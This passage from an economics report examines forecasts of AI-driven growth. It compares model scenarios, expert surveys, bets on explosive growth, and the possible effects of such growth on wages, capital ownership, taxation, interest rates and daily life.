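| OECD | June 2025 | 10 years, US and UK | +0.4 to 1.3 (labour productivity) | Wide use in finance, computing and similar services |
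| Aghion and Bunel | June 2024 | 10 years | +0.7 to 1.3 | Gains like those from computers or electricity |
| Goldman Sachs | March 2023 | 10 years after wide adoption | +1.5 (labour productivity) | AI could replace up to a quarter of current work |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | May 2023 | 10 years | +2.8 | Cognitive workers become 30% more productive and innovate faster |
| Karger and colleagues (economists) | March 2026 | 2045–49 | 2.5%, or 3.5% if AI progress is rapid | Slow adoption and an ageing population |
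| Jones and Tonetti | March 2026 | 2075 | 2.5% per person | Machines keep improving at their historical pace |
| Moll and Imas | September 2026 | 10–15 years | 4–5% | The conditions for explosive growth do not all hold |
| Korinek and colleagues | September 2026 | Year to January 2030 | 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% | AI does 4%, 12% or 30% of the work people did before |
| Korinek and Suh | March 2024 | 20 years | 18% | AI can do every task within 20 years |
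| GATE | March 2025 | By 2035 | 30% | Investors with perfect foresight spend trillions on AI |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2023 | This century | Over 30%, at about even odds | AI can replace human workers |

Most of the highest growth figures are conditional, and people who build a model may not expect the growth it projects. Cunningham quotes Erdil, who led the work on GATE, as saying that he does not personally predict that US growth will average 30 percent a year over the next ten years.

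### Three scenarios for 2030

Anthropic published the paper by Korinek and colleagues through its Anthropic Institute. Charles Jones, a co-author, also wrote much of the work on weak links. Anthropic gains if people believe its products will transform the economy, and the paper's estimate of how many tasks AI already affects is based on use of Claude, the company's own model. The equations and inputs are public, though, and anyone can change them in an online version of the economic model. The scenarios are meant for comparing assumptions, and the paper gives no probabilities for them.

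In the model, AI can do or assist with cognitive work, meaning the management, professional, sales and office jobs that employ 62 percent of American workers. AI cannot do manual work, because the model leaves out advances in robotics. All three scenarios start in mid-2026, when AI can affect 14 percent of the economy's tasks and people use it for a tenth of that work. The table gives the assumptions and results for the start of 2030. Without AI, the economy would grow 2 percent a year.

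| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work that uses AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work that needs no person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 that AI takes over | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
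| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The growth rates are continuous, so 15.4 percent is equivalent to about 16.6 percent with yearly compounding. To a first approximation, the gain in TFP comes from a multiplication much like Acemoglu's:

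gain in TFP ≈ labour share × tasks affected × share of that work using AI × productivity gain

The last term is a logarithm, 0.3 in the modest scenario and 0.8 in the extreme one. The modest scenario gives 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.7 percent, which is what Acemoglu expects over a decade. The extreme scenario gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 14 percent. That gain is 20 times as large because each of the three assumptions about AI is two and a half to three times as high as in the modest scenario, and they are multiplied together. GDP rises by more than TFP because companies also invest in more capital.

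In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, partly because a software engineer cannot quickly become an electrician and partly because wages adjust slowly. If cognitive wages fell at once to the level at which employers would hire everyone, unemployment among these workers would be only 2.6 percent, but their pay would be 42 percent lower than without AI. In the main version, labour receives a much smaller share of a much larger economy, so total pay is almost the same as without AI, and nearly all the extra income goes to the owners of capital.

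Some AI company leaders have predicted changes on this scale. Dario Amodei suggested in 2025 that AI could bring growth of 10 to 15 percent and could also push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years. Karger and colleagues also quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as predicting that "whole classes of jobs" will disappear while AI creates unprecedented wealth.

### Why research adds so little by 2030

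Faster research contributes almost nothing to growth in any of the three scenarios. Korinek and colleagues assume that the country spends the same share of GDP on research with or without AI. Research input therefore rises only as much as GDP does, by about a third in the extreme scenario. The returns to research are 0.35, so if this increase were permanent, it would eventually raise the stock of ideas by only about 10 percent. Most of that gain would take decades, and by 2030 the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent higher than without AI.

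The paper describes these effects as likely lower bounds. In the model, new ideas do not help AI take over more tasks, and AI's ability to improve itself is captured only by the assumed productivity gains. This rules out the feedback loops in Davidson and colleagues' work, which Korinek also co-wrote. The model also prevents the number of AI researchers from growing much faster than GDP, although computing capacity has been doing so for years.

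In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent almost entirely because AI automates ordinary work, as Erdil and Barnett would expect. If AI also multiplied research effort, growth could be higher, but the effect by 2030 would depend on how quickly companies could put the new ideas to use.

Other assumptions probably make the extreme scenario too fast. In that scenario, the economy has 56 percent more capital by 2030 than it would have without AI. Capital is normally worth about three and a half years of GDP, so the extra capital is worth nearly two years of GDP, and people would have to build most of it in three and a half years. Building it would take roughly half of GDP every year, on top of the quarter that the model's economy normally invests. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more capital than past saving rates would supply, but argue that investors around the world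 would pay for the computing. If the supply of capital responds only a third as strongly, GDP is 21 percent higher than without AI instead of 32 percent.

Growth of 20 to 30 percent a year would also end unless robots took over manual work. The model's formulas imply that infinitely productive AI for all cognitive tasks would raise output only about sevenfold, even if people could add any amount of capital at today's rate of return. That equals about nine years of growth at 25 percent.

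### What the public expects

The same project included a survey of 10,980 American adults in August 2026. The median respondent expected AI to do six of eight listed tasks as well as a skilled professional by 2030, but thought people would use it for only 40 percent of the work it could do. Thirty-nine percent expected AI to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2030, while 40 percent said it never would.

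Korinek and colleagues ran each person's answers through their model and got a median growth rate of 5.3 percent for the year to January 2030. When Karger and colleagues asked a different sample of the public to forecast growth directly, the median was 2.4 percent a year for 2025 to 2029. The two figures cover different periods, but the model's figure would still be about 3.7 percent if averaged over the same five years. The direct forecasts may be lower because people allow for wars, recessions and other problems the model leaves out, or because they haven't worked out what their expectations of AI imply for the economy.

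### The Forecasting Research Institute survey

The direct forecasts come from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with economists from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The survey took eight hours to complete on average. The researchers had invited almost 4,900 experts, so those who took part may not be typical. Only two of the economists came from a group chosen for their prominence.

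Respondents first forecast American growth given everything they expected about AI and the rest of the world, then forecast it again assuming "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, automated researchers do years of work in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. AI also does these things as cheaply and reliably as people do today. On average, the economists thought there was a 14 percent chance of progress this fast.

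The table gives median forecasts of yearly GDP growth, averaged over five years.

| Group | 2025–29 | 2045–49 | 2025–29, rapid AI progress | 2045–49, rapid AI progress | Chance of growth above 10% in 2045–49, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | About 5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | About 10% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | About 6% |
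| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | About 7% |

Without the assumption of rapid progress, every group's forecasts implied a chance of around 1 percent that growth would exceed 10 percent in 2045–49. The chance of 20 to 30 percent growth would be lower still. Karger and colleagues calculated the 1 percent figures from curves fitted to each person's low, middle and high forecasts, so the figures are a rough guide to extreme outcomes.

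Even 2.5 percent is higher than most official and private forecasts. Eight of the nine forecasts the researchers compared for 2025–29 were between 1.9 and 2.1 percent, and the two for the late 2040s were 1.3 and 1.6 percent. The economists therefore seem to expect some benefit from AI, but not a break from past growth.

The economists forecast 3.5 percent growth after rapid progress, but the growth models in this debate would predict much more from AI that could do most work and most research. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, reports that economists cited slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and political conflict as limits on growth. Several also doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none has done so.

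Slow adoption is a good reason for a low forecast for 2025–29, but a weaker one for 2045–49, when such AI would have existed for at least 15 years. The survey also covered only these two periods, so it could miss a burst of growth between them. An economy that grew by 20 percent a year through the 2030s and then slowed would fit both forecasts.

Karger and colleagues found that differences between scenarios for AI progress accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in experts' growth forecasts for 2045–49. Most of the rest was individual forecasters' uncertainty about what would happen in a given scenario, and about a quarter was disagreement between forecasters about the same scenario. This contradicts Cunningham's earlier argument that economists disagree mostly about whether highly capable AI will arrive. The 5 percent figure would be higher if more respondents had thought rapid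 progress likely, because an unlikely scenario adds little to the total variation.

A second group answered a shorter version of the survey in February and early March 2026, as part of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys the same experts. Its economists gave rapid progress a median chance of 20 percent, compared with 10 percent in the main survey. Assuming rapid progress, they forecast growth of 4 percent a year for 2045–49, and the panel's AI experts forecast 6 percent. Opinion may have shifted over the winter, but the groups also differed in makeup. Both surveys ended before AI solved a series of famous mathematical problems later in the year, so respondents might give slow progress a lower probability if surveyed again.

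### Bets on fast growth

In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet a total of $60,000 on explosive growth against $240,000 from Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted American GDP per person rises by at least 15 percent within a year. The bet compares a quarter's figure with the highest quarterly figure up to a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession would not count. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics someday include AI systems in the population. The stakes rise with consumer prices.

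At these odds, the bet breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. One side need only believe that the chance is higher than that, and the other that it is lower. MacAskill's side may need a somewhat higher chance for the bet to be worthwhile, since extra money would probably matter less to them in a much richer economy. In the extreme scenario for 2030, GDP per person grows by about 16 percent in a year, which would be barely enough for MacAskill's side to win.

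An older bet, between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders, sets a higher bar and allows more time. Barnett wins if world product or world energy consumption exceeds its previous yearly peak by more than 30 percent in any year by January 1, 2043. If he wins, Sanders pays him the value at that time of index fund shares that cost $4,000 in July 2023. Otherwise Barnett pays Sanders the value of shares that cost $1,000, so this bet also breaks even at a 20 percent chance of Barnett winning. Payment in shares should hold its value better than a fixed sum if the economy booms.

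The economist Bryan Caplan made a similar bet with Barnett, for half the amounts and without the energy clause. Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet* reprints these terms. He expects hundreds of bottlenecks, above all political ones, and asks how world output could more than double in a year when building permits can take a decade. His point about permits is reasonable, but Barnett needs growth of only 30 percent to win.

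These bets reveal the views of a handful of people. Far more money stands behind interest rates, which also reflect expectations of growth.

### Output so far

American GDP grew an average of 2.4 percent a year over the five years to 2025. Output per hour grew 1.9 percent a year and total factor productivity 1 percent. These are ordinary rates, although a five-year average would hide a change that began only recently.

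AI has raised GDP so far partly because companies are spending so much on it. Oxford Economics' *US AI Tracker* (2026) estimates that AI spending added 0.4 percentage points to American GDP growth in 2025, and forecasts a similar contribution in 2026. Building a data centre counts towards GDP whether or not the AI it runs later makes anyone more productive. The spending adds to growth only while it keeps rising.

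In September 2026 Korinek and colleagues still described AI's effects on the labour market as fairly muted, despite rapid growth in its use. This fits both their modest scenario and the early part of their extreme one, because the two diverge almost entirely after 2027. Ordinary growth in 2026 is therefore evidence against forecasts of an immediate boom, but it is little evidence about growth in the 2030s.

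### Forecasting records

Forecasts of AI progress have been easier to check. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

Todd's examples concern AI's abilities and the revenue of AI companies, not GDP. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the two companies reached $100 billion in July. Todd predicted that AI models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94 percent by September. Revenue of $100 billion is about 0.3 percent of American GDP, so AI companies can far exceed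 expectations without much effect on national growth.

These errors are a reason to expect capable AI sooner than the survey's respondents did, but correcting them would not change the respondents' growth forecasts very much. Even if AI progresses rapidly, the economists' median forecast is growth of only 3.5 percent in 2045–49. Nobody can check whether that figure is too low, because it depends on how the economy responds to AI that does not exist yet. Likewise, the company leaders' good record on AI's abilities lends some support to their forecasts of more capable systems, but much less to Amodei's forecast of 10 to 15 percent growth.

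## Wages, profits and interest rates

Suppose an economy grows by 25 percent a year for ten years while the labour share of income falls from 60 to 10 percent. Out of every $100 of income at the start, workers receive $60 and the owners of capital $40. After ten years, that $100 has grown to $931. Workers receive $93 of it, 55 percent more than before, and owners receive $838, 21 times as much as before.

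Total pay would rise by about 4.5 percent a year in this example, which is fast for a rich country. It would fall only if the labour share dropped below 6.4 percent. But if everyone works, a person who earns the average wage and owns nothing would go from 60 percent of the average income to 10 percent. The 55 percent gain is also an average, so some workers could gain far more while others lost all their wages.

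### While some work still needs people

When machines make most things cheap, pay rises for work that only people can do, which economists call the Baumol effect. If food, cars and software cost almost nothing, for example, people can spend most of their money on nursing, and nurses' pay rises because machines cannot supply more nurses. But automation also sends displaced workers into the remaining jobs, which pushes pay down.

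Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) describes the effect on wages as a race between automation and capital accumulation. Its model ranks tasks by the computation a machine needs to do them, and each year machines become able to do harder ones. Building more machines raises wages by making human work relatively scarce, but automating more tasks lowers wages if people cannot build machines fast enough to do the work.

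The table applies their long-run formulas, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, to a case where some human tasks always remain.

| Share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | Growth of output | Growth of wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% | 18% |
| 12% | 18% | 12% |
| 15% | 18% | 6% |
| 20% | 18% | None, after a fall |

Up to 9 percent a year, faster automation raises output and wages equally. Beyond that, the supply of machines limits growth, so automating more tasks adds displaced workers without adding to long-run growth. (The paper says that the labour share approaches one when the rate is between 9 and 18 percent. That must be a slip, since its own formulas have wages growing more slowly than output.)

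Wages can also fall sharply and then recover, so a collapse would not prove that human work had permanently lost its value. In one simulation, machines take over a large share of tasks within a few years, and then progress slows. Wages collapse, but around the ninth year people have built enough machines to make labour scarce again, and wages start to rise.

Wages do not recover if machines eventually do everything. If full automation takes 20 years, wages grow slightly at first and collapse before machines take over the last task. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. Scarce resources can make wages fall sooner. When Korinek and Suh add land or minerals that earn 10 percent of income, wages peak after about ten years even in their slowest scenario.

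### Once machines can do everything

No employer needs to pay a person more than a machine costs for the same work. In Korinek and Suh's model, a worker then earns as much as one unit of capital. With their figures, the wage falls to 64 percent below its starting level and stays there, while output grows by 18 percent a year.

How far wages fall depends on what a replacement machine costs. Those figures imply a cost of about eight and a half months of a worker's present wages. Erdil and Besiroglu's production formula for the United States gives a similar result. It implies an average wage of about $78,000 a year in 2019, which would fall to $23,000 if an AI worker cost $15,000 to build, or to $45,000 if it cost $150,000.

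Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, argues that a person's work is worth the computing power it saves, so wages stay above zero but cannot exceed the cost of the computing power needed to replicate the work. Restrepo expects machines to take over all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy or maintaining infrastructure. People might keep some of the other work, perhaps in crafts, hospitality and live performance, but the same limit would apply to their pay, since employers would automate those jobs if wages rose above it.

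As computing power expands, labour's share of income approaches zero. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain's at 10^15 to 10^18. On the lower estimate for the brain, 3.6 billion workers have several thousand times as much capacity as all computers. If computing power kept doubling every seven months, as it has recently, computers would catch up in about seven years on the lower estimate and about 13 on the higher one.

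Restrepo argues that workers as a group will earn at least as much as before. They could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so in a competitive economy their total pay cannot be lower than that. The proof starts from an economy with no computers and treats labour and computing as the only scarce inputs. But real workers also use machines and buildings, which mostly belong to someone else. In Korinek and Suh's model, the rent on capital roughly triples after full automation. At that rent, workers in a zone with today's amount of capital per worker would owe more than they produced, leaving nothing for wages.

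Automated research could keep wages rising, because better technology makes everything more productive, including people. In the version of Restrepo's model that includes research, wages grow at the same rate as technology, while output also grows with the number of computers. If β is 3.1, the estimate for the United States, and output grows by 25 percent a year, wages grow by about 6 percent a year. The labour share would then fall from 60 percent to about 12 percent in ten years, close to the example at the start.

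Average wages don't show how uneven the transition might be. If computing power is scarce, companies automate each kind of work gradually and workers have time to move to other jobs. If computing power is plentiful but companies lack the know-how to automate the work, a breakthrough can eliminate an occupation almost at once. The last people with a skill that machines lack could earn very high wages until machines acquire it.

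### Who owns the capital

Most of the new income would go to people who already own a lot. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, reports that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42 percent held no shares in 2022. Homes make up about half of the wealth held by the poorer half of the population. Inexpensive houses do not help build robots, so their value might rise much less than that of companies.

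Trammell and Patel revive the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth tends to become more concentrated with each generation, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past. When the rich accumulated more capital, its return fell and wages rose, because machines needed people to run them. Under full automation, machines would no longer need people, so this effect would no longer limit the concentration of wealth.

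If the economy grew by 20 to 30 percent a year, small differences in returns would compound into large differences in wealth, and ordinary savers may find it hard to get the highest returns. Private companies, whose shares the public cannot easily buy, held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and now hold 19 percent.

Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for incomes before taxes and transfers and 0.75 for wealth. Trammell and Patel suggest that the coefficient for incomes could reach about 0.95. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Inheritance would largely determine who was rich, because nobody could build a fortune from wages. Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, combining imported machines with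 their own underused labour.

### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel conclude that limiting inequality will require a steeply progressive tax on capital, preferably a global one. They favour taxing large inheritances in particular. People seem to care less about what they leave behind than about what they will spend themselves, so an inheritance tax should do less to discourage saving than other taxes on capital would.

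Taxing capital would slow growth far more under full automation than it does today. In Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, capital earns 40 percent a year after depreciation. Their formula for saving implies that a tax taking half of this return would cut growth from 18 to 8 percent a year.

Owners could also move their capital abroad quickly. Suppose two countries start with equal amounts of capital, one raises its taxes, and investors put all their new profits into the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much capital as the high-tax country after about eight years at a return of 5 percent, but after less than two years at 26 percent.

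Albrecht (2026) objects in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that the labour share reaches zero only under extreme assumptions. If AI equipment loses 30 percent of its value each year because better models replace it, and savers want a return of 3 percent, capital must yield at least 33 percent forever for accumulation to continue. Otherwise accumulation eventually stops, with a labour share of perhaps 20 or 30 percent. This is a strong objection to endless accumulation, but it matters less for a decade of 25 percent growth, during which capital would have to yield that much anyway. A labour share of 20 percent would still be a huge change for people who own no capital.

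Albrecht also argues that workers would bear much of a capital tax. If savers refuse to invest below a certain return, a tax reduces the number of machines until the pre-tax return is high enough for them to invest again, and wages fall. This holds as long as workers need machines to be productive, and in Korinek and Suh's race, new capital keeps wages up. After full automation, wages depend on what a machine can do and no longer on how many machines there are, so a tax would slow growth without directly lowering pay. The same tax could therefore hurt workers during the transition and help them afterwards.

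Other taxes do less damage. Owners cannot move land abroad, but natural resources earn only about 5 percent of world income, which limits what a tax on them can raise. A flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally among everyone, would not discourage saving. In a later addition to the essay, Trammell and Patel accept this but point out that a few people could still end up owning nearly all the capital. A consumption tax could therefore suit governments that mainly want to guarantee everyone an income, but those worried about concentrated power would have to tax wealth itself.

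### Why interest rates would rise

People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more. Suppose someone lends a dollar for a year at a real interest rate r. Two things make the repayment less attractive than a dollar today:

- Impatience, ρ (rho), is how much people prefer a dollar now to a dollar next year when they are equally rich in both years.
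- Aversion to uneven consumption, γ (gamma), measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, someone twice as rich values it half as much. If γ is 2, they value it a quarter as much.

If consumption grows at rate g, people are willing to lend only when

1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^γ

For small rates, this is approximately

r = ρ + γ × g

With impatience of 1 percent and consumption growth of 2 percent a year, the interest rate is 3 percent if γ is 1 and 5 percent if γ is 2. If consumption grows by 25 percent a year, the rate is 26 percent if γ is 1 and 51 percent if γ is 2 (58 percent with yearly compounding). *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) gives a rate of about 35 percent for growth of 30 percent.

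Borrowers could pay such rates because machines would earn returns that high. In Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, impatience is 4 percent, γ is 2 and growth is 18 percent, so savers want a return of 40 percent (4 + 2 × 18), which is exactly what capital yields after depreciation.

### Mortgages, public debt and share prices

The table shows what these interest rates would do to some familiar sums. All amounts are in today's prices.

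| | 3% | 26% | 51% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly payment on a new $300,000 mortgage over 30 years | $15,300 | $78,100 | $153,000 |
| Value today of $1 million in 20 years | $554,000 | $9,800 | $260 |
| Value of a building that earns a constant $10,000 a year | $333,000 | $38,500 | $19,600 |
| Interest on public debt equal to a year's GDP | 3% of GDP | 26% of GDP | 51% of GDP |

Few people could afford a new mortgage unless their incomes were growing quickly. A family that had already fixed its rate at 3 percent would keep paying $15,300 a year, but at a market rate of 26 percent, its remaining payments would together be worth only about $59,000 to the lender. Banks, insurers and pension funds that hold many long-term loans and bonds could fail even as the economy boomed.

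Governments would gain on old long-term debt in the same way, but they would have to refinance the rest at higher rates. If the economy and tax revenue both grow by 25 percent a year, a government can pay 26 percent interest almost entirely with new borrowing, and its debt barely rises relative to GDP. At 51 percent interest, the debt would soon become unmanageable. Silicon Continent's *r without g* warns that Europe could face higher world interest rates without sharing in the growth that caused them. With growth of 2 percent and an interest rate of 26 percent, a country's debt would rise from 100 to about 124 percent of GDP in the first year, even if taxes covered all its other spending.

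Share prices could move either way, because profits would grow faster but investors would discount future profits more heavily. If dividends grow forever at the same rate as consumption, then approximately

share price ÷ yearly dividend = 1 / (r − g) = 1 / (ρ + (γ − 1) × g)

If γ is 1, the ratio of share prices to dividends is 100 whatever the growth rate. If γ is 2, the ratio is 33 at 2 percent growth and only about 4 at 25 percent. Shares would then lose most of their value when investors first expected the boom, and dividends would have to grow at 25 percent a year for almost ten years to make up the loss. Owners would still do well if the capital share rose at the same time, or if their companies took business from others.

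The same formula applies to land. If land were scarce enough for rents to grow as fast as the economy, land prices could rise sharply if γ is 1 and fall if γ is 2. An ordinary house whose rent barely rose would lose value in both cases.

High interest rates would discourage long projects most. At a rate of 26 percent, a tunnel that pays off only after 20 years would have to return about 100 times its cost. Private companies would also have less reason to pay for research with distant benefits, though AI might shorten the wait.

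### What bond markets expect

If interest rates depend on expected growth, current rates should already reflect whether investors expect a boom. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) tested this relationship in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. They used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, to measure real interest rates fairly directly. They also compared ordinary bonds with professional forecasts of inflation and growth for 89 countries.

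When forecasters raised their estimate of long-run growth by one percentage point, real interest rates rose by 0.2 to 1 points, and by 0.53 on average. Higher rates also tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. If the average held far outside the range of the data, a rise in expected growth from 2 to 25 percent would raise real rates by 12 points. But changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in interest rates, so a small effect from AI would be hard to detect.

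At the end of 2022, the American government could borrow for ten years at a real rate of 1.6 percent. Chow and colleagues calculate that this would correspond to growth of about 2.6 percent a year. In the January 2023 post that led to the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also pointed to low rates on 30- to 50-year bonds. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or investors were badly underestimating it. Fear of extinction should also raise rates, since people who expect to die have no reason to save. Low rates therefore suggest that neither a boom nor a catastrophe was widely expected.

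Low real interest rates are much weaker evidence against a modest chance of a boom than against a certain one. Suppose investors expect growth of 2 percent a year, but think there is a 20 percent chance that it will jump to 25 percent in ten years and stay there for a decade. If γ (how sharply the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer) is 1, certainty of the boom would raise the 20-year real interest rate by about 10 percentage points, while a 20 percent chance would raise it by less than 1 point. The effect is so small because a bond is worth most to people if the boom doesn't happen and they stay relatively poor, which is still 80 percent likely. Even a very high γ would raise the rate by only 1.1 points. The American ten-year real rate rose by more than twice that in 2022 alone, mainly because the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation.

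Critics also doubt that expected growth has to raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth can take different forms. If it brings new goods that people badly want, such as extra years of healthy life, a future dollar could stay valuable and people might keep saving. Chow and colleagues accept this exception.

Another objection is that people who own few shares might fear losing their wages to AI and buy safe bonds as protection, which would push interest rates down. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes results from a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent but the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. Shares then have to return over 20 percentage points more than bonds, up from 6. If Maresca is right, the formula still describes the return that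 a rich investor demands, but government bond yields no longer measure it.

Bond prices seem to react to AI. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied American government bonds around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term rates fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

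In the standard model, lower rates mean that investors expected slower growth or saw less chance of an extreme outcome, whether catastrophe or vast abundance. If slower expected growth explained the whole effect, each release would have lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. Thirty such releases would lower it by 1.5 points, most of the normal growth rate, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi also consider explanations that are consistent with faster growth, including Maresca's. For example, AI might improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer.

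The estimated effect of AI on interest rates also depends on which model releases a study includes. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added models that anyone can download and modify. Long-term rates rose after their release but fell after the release of closed models. The total effect may therefore be smaller than estimates based only on closed models.

By the summer of 2026, bonds still showed no sign that investors were confident of a boom. In *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, Klein (2026) compared real interest rates in August with those of the last American productivity boom, which began in the 1990s and raised growth in output per hour from 1.7 to 3.6 percent a year for about eight years. Klein judged the August rates too low to be consistent with even a boom of that size. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) reported that Federal Reserve policymakers were debating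 how AI would affect interest rates.

The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, and forecasters expect them to spend roughly double that in 2026. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless they can expect profits to grow on a similar scale. But a company can earn such profits by taking over work that other firms' employees do now, so its spending may be better evidence of how it expects income to be split than of whether it expects growth of 25 percent a year.

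## Changes in daily life, government and the statistics

After ten years of growth at 25 percent, an economy produces 9.3 times as much as it did at the start. That figure is simple arithmetic, but claims about prices and spending shares come from models and hold only if the models' assumptions are correct. What people would buy, how governments would cope and whether countries would fight are conjecture, though history is some guide.

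### Nine times the output

Average world income is now roughly a quarter of the American average. A ninefold rise in world output would raise it to a little over twice the present American level, so much of the increase could consist of things that rich people already have.

The table shows one way to reach the total, valued at today's prices. The multiples are conjecture, and only the sum is arithmetic.

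| | Output today | Multiple | Output after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 8 | 1.5 | 12 |
| Housing | 15 | 2 | 30 |
| Services that people provide in person | 25 | 1.5 | 37 |
| Medicine | 12 | 6 | 72 |
| Manufactured goods, software and entertainment | 20 | 14 | 280 |
| Investment in machines, power stations and chips | 20 | 25 | 500 |
| Total | 100 | 9.3 | 931 |

In this version people consume only 5.4 times as much as before, because more than half of output goes into investment. If investment stayed at a fifth of output, consumption would rise ninefold, as output does, and people would have to find far more they wanted to buy.

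Products whose cost lies mainly in design and assembly are the most likely to become cheap. The official American price of a computer of given quality, for example, fell by about three quarters between 2005 and 2018, according to Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI?* (2026). Software costs almost nothing to copy, so cheap programming would make most of it nearly free. Most medicines also cost little to manufacture, but new ones would still have to go through trials, so people might get today's medicines very cheaply some years before they got many better ones.

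Land would stay scarce, and so would anything whose value depends on rank. Only a tenth of families can live in the most sought-after tenth of homes. If everyone's income rose ninefold, families would bid nine times as much for those homes, and mostly the same families would get them.

Human company is scarce because nobody has more than 24 hours in a day. If a quarter of workers now provide services in person, moving everyone else into that work could at most quadruple the hours of service. In *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), Charles Jones expects people to keep paying to watch other people, and he would rather watch Lionel Messi play football than watch a team of robots.

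### Working less

People who earn more may choose to work less. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that incomes in rich countries would rise four- to eightfold within a century and that people would then work about 15 hours a week. Incomes have risen roughly as much as he predicted, but people still work far more than 15 hours.

American workers averaged about 3,000 hours a year in 1870 and average about 1,800 now, while income per person has risen around 18-fold. Hours fell by an average of about 12 percent each time income doubled. If that pattern continued, a ninefold rise in income would cut the working year to about 1,200 hours, or 23 hours a week. With a labour share of 60 percent, output would be about a fifth lower than if hours had stayed the same, a loss of roughly one year's growth at 25 percent. If machines did all the work, shorter hours would not reduce output.

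The pattern depends on workers sharing in the growth. In the earlier example where the labour share falls to 10 percent, total pay rises by only 55 percent, and under the same relationship hours fall by just 7 percent. Many people would also work less because they had lost their jobs rather than chosen a shorter week.

GDP does not count the value of free time. Jones compares France with the United States, where GDP per person is 50 percent higher. French people work less, live about two and a half years longer and have more equal incomes. When these differences are counted, each adds about ten percentage points to the French figure, and together they bring France to around 95 percent of the American level.

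People probably want only so many goods, since few families want ten refrigerators, but their desire for more years of healthy life may have no such limit and could grow as life gets more comfortable. Conversable Economist suggests that several extra decades of health for the average person could matter more than any effect AI has on GDP.

### Public business that takes years

One year of growth at 25 percent expands the economy about as much as 11 years at 2 percent. The table applies this ratio to some public processes that take years.

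| Process | Time taken | Growth of the economy meanwhile | Time for the same growth at 2 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cancer test of a chemical on rodents | 2 years | 1.6-fold | 23 years |
| American federal budget, from first plans to the end of the year it covers | 2.5 years | 1.7-fold | 28 years |
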